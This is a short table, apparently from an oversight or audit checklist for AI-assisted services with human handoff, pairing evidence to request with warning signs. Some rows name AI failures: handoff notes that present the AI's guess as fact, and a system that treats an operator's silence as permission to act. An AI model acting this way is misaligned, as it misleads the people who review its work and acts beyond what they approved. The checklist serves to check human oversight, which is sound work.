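| Three real handoff notes, beside the full records | A note omits the user's goal or presents the AI's guess as fact |
| Operators' decisions on cases with a wrong AI recommendation | They mostly follow it |
| Proof that the operator on duty can carry out the action | They have to find someone else to approve it |
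| Staffing and waits on the busiest day of the past year | The company has only averages |
| What the system does if nobody answers | It waits somewhere harmful, or treats silence as permission |
| Reports of the latest surge, absence and transfer drills | There are none, or nobody fixed what failed |
| Test results for the model version now in use | They describe an earlier version |
| The name of the person who can restrict or stop the service | That person can't be reached at night |
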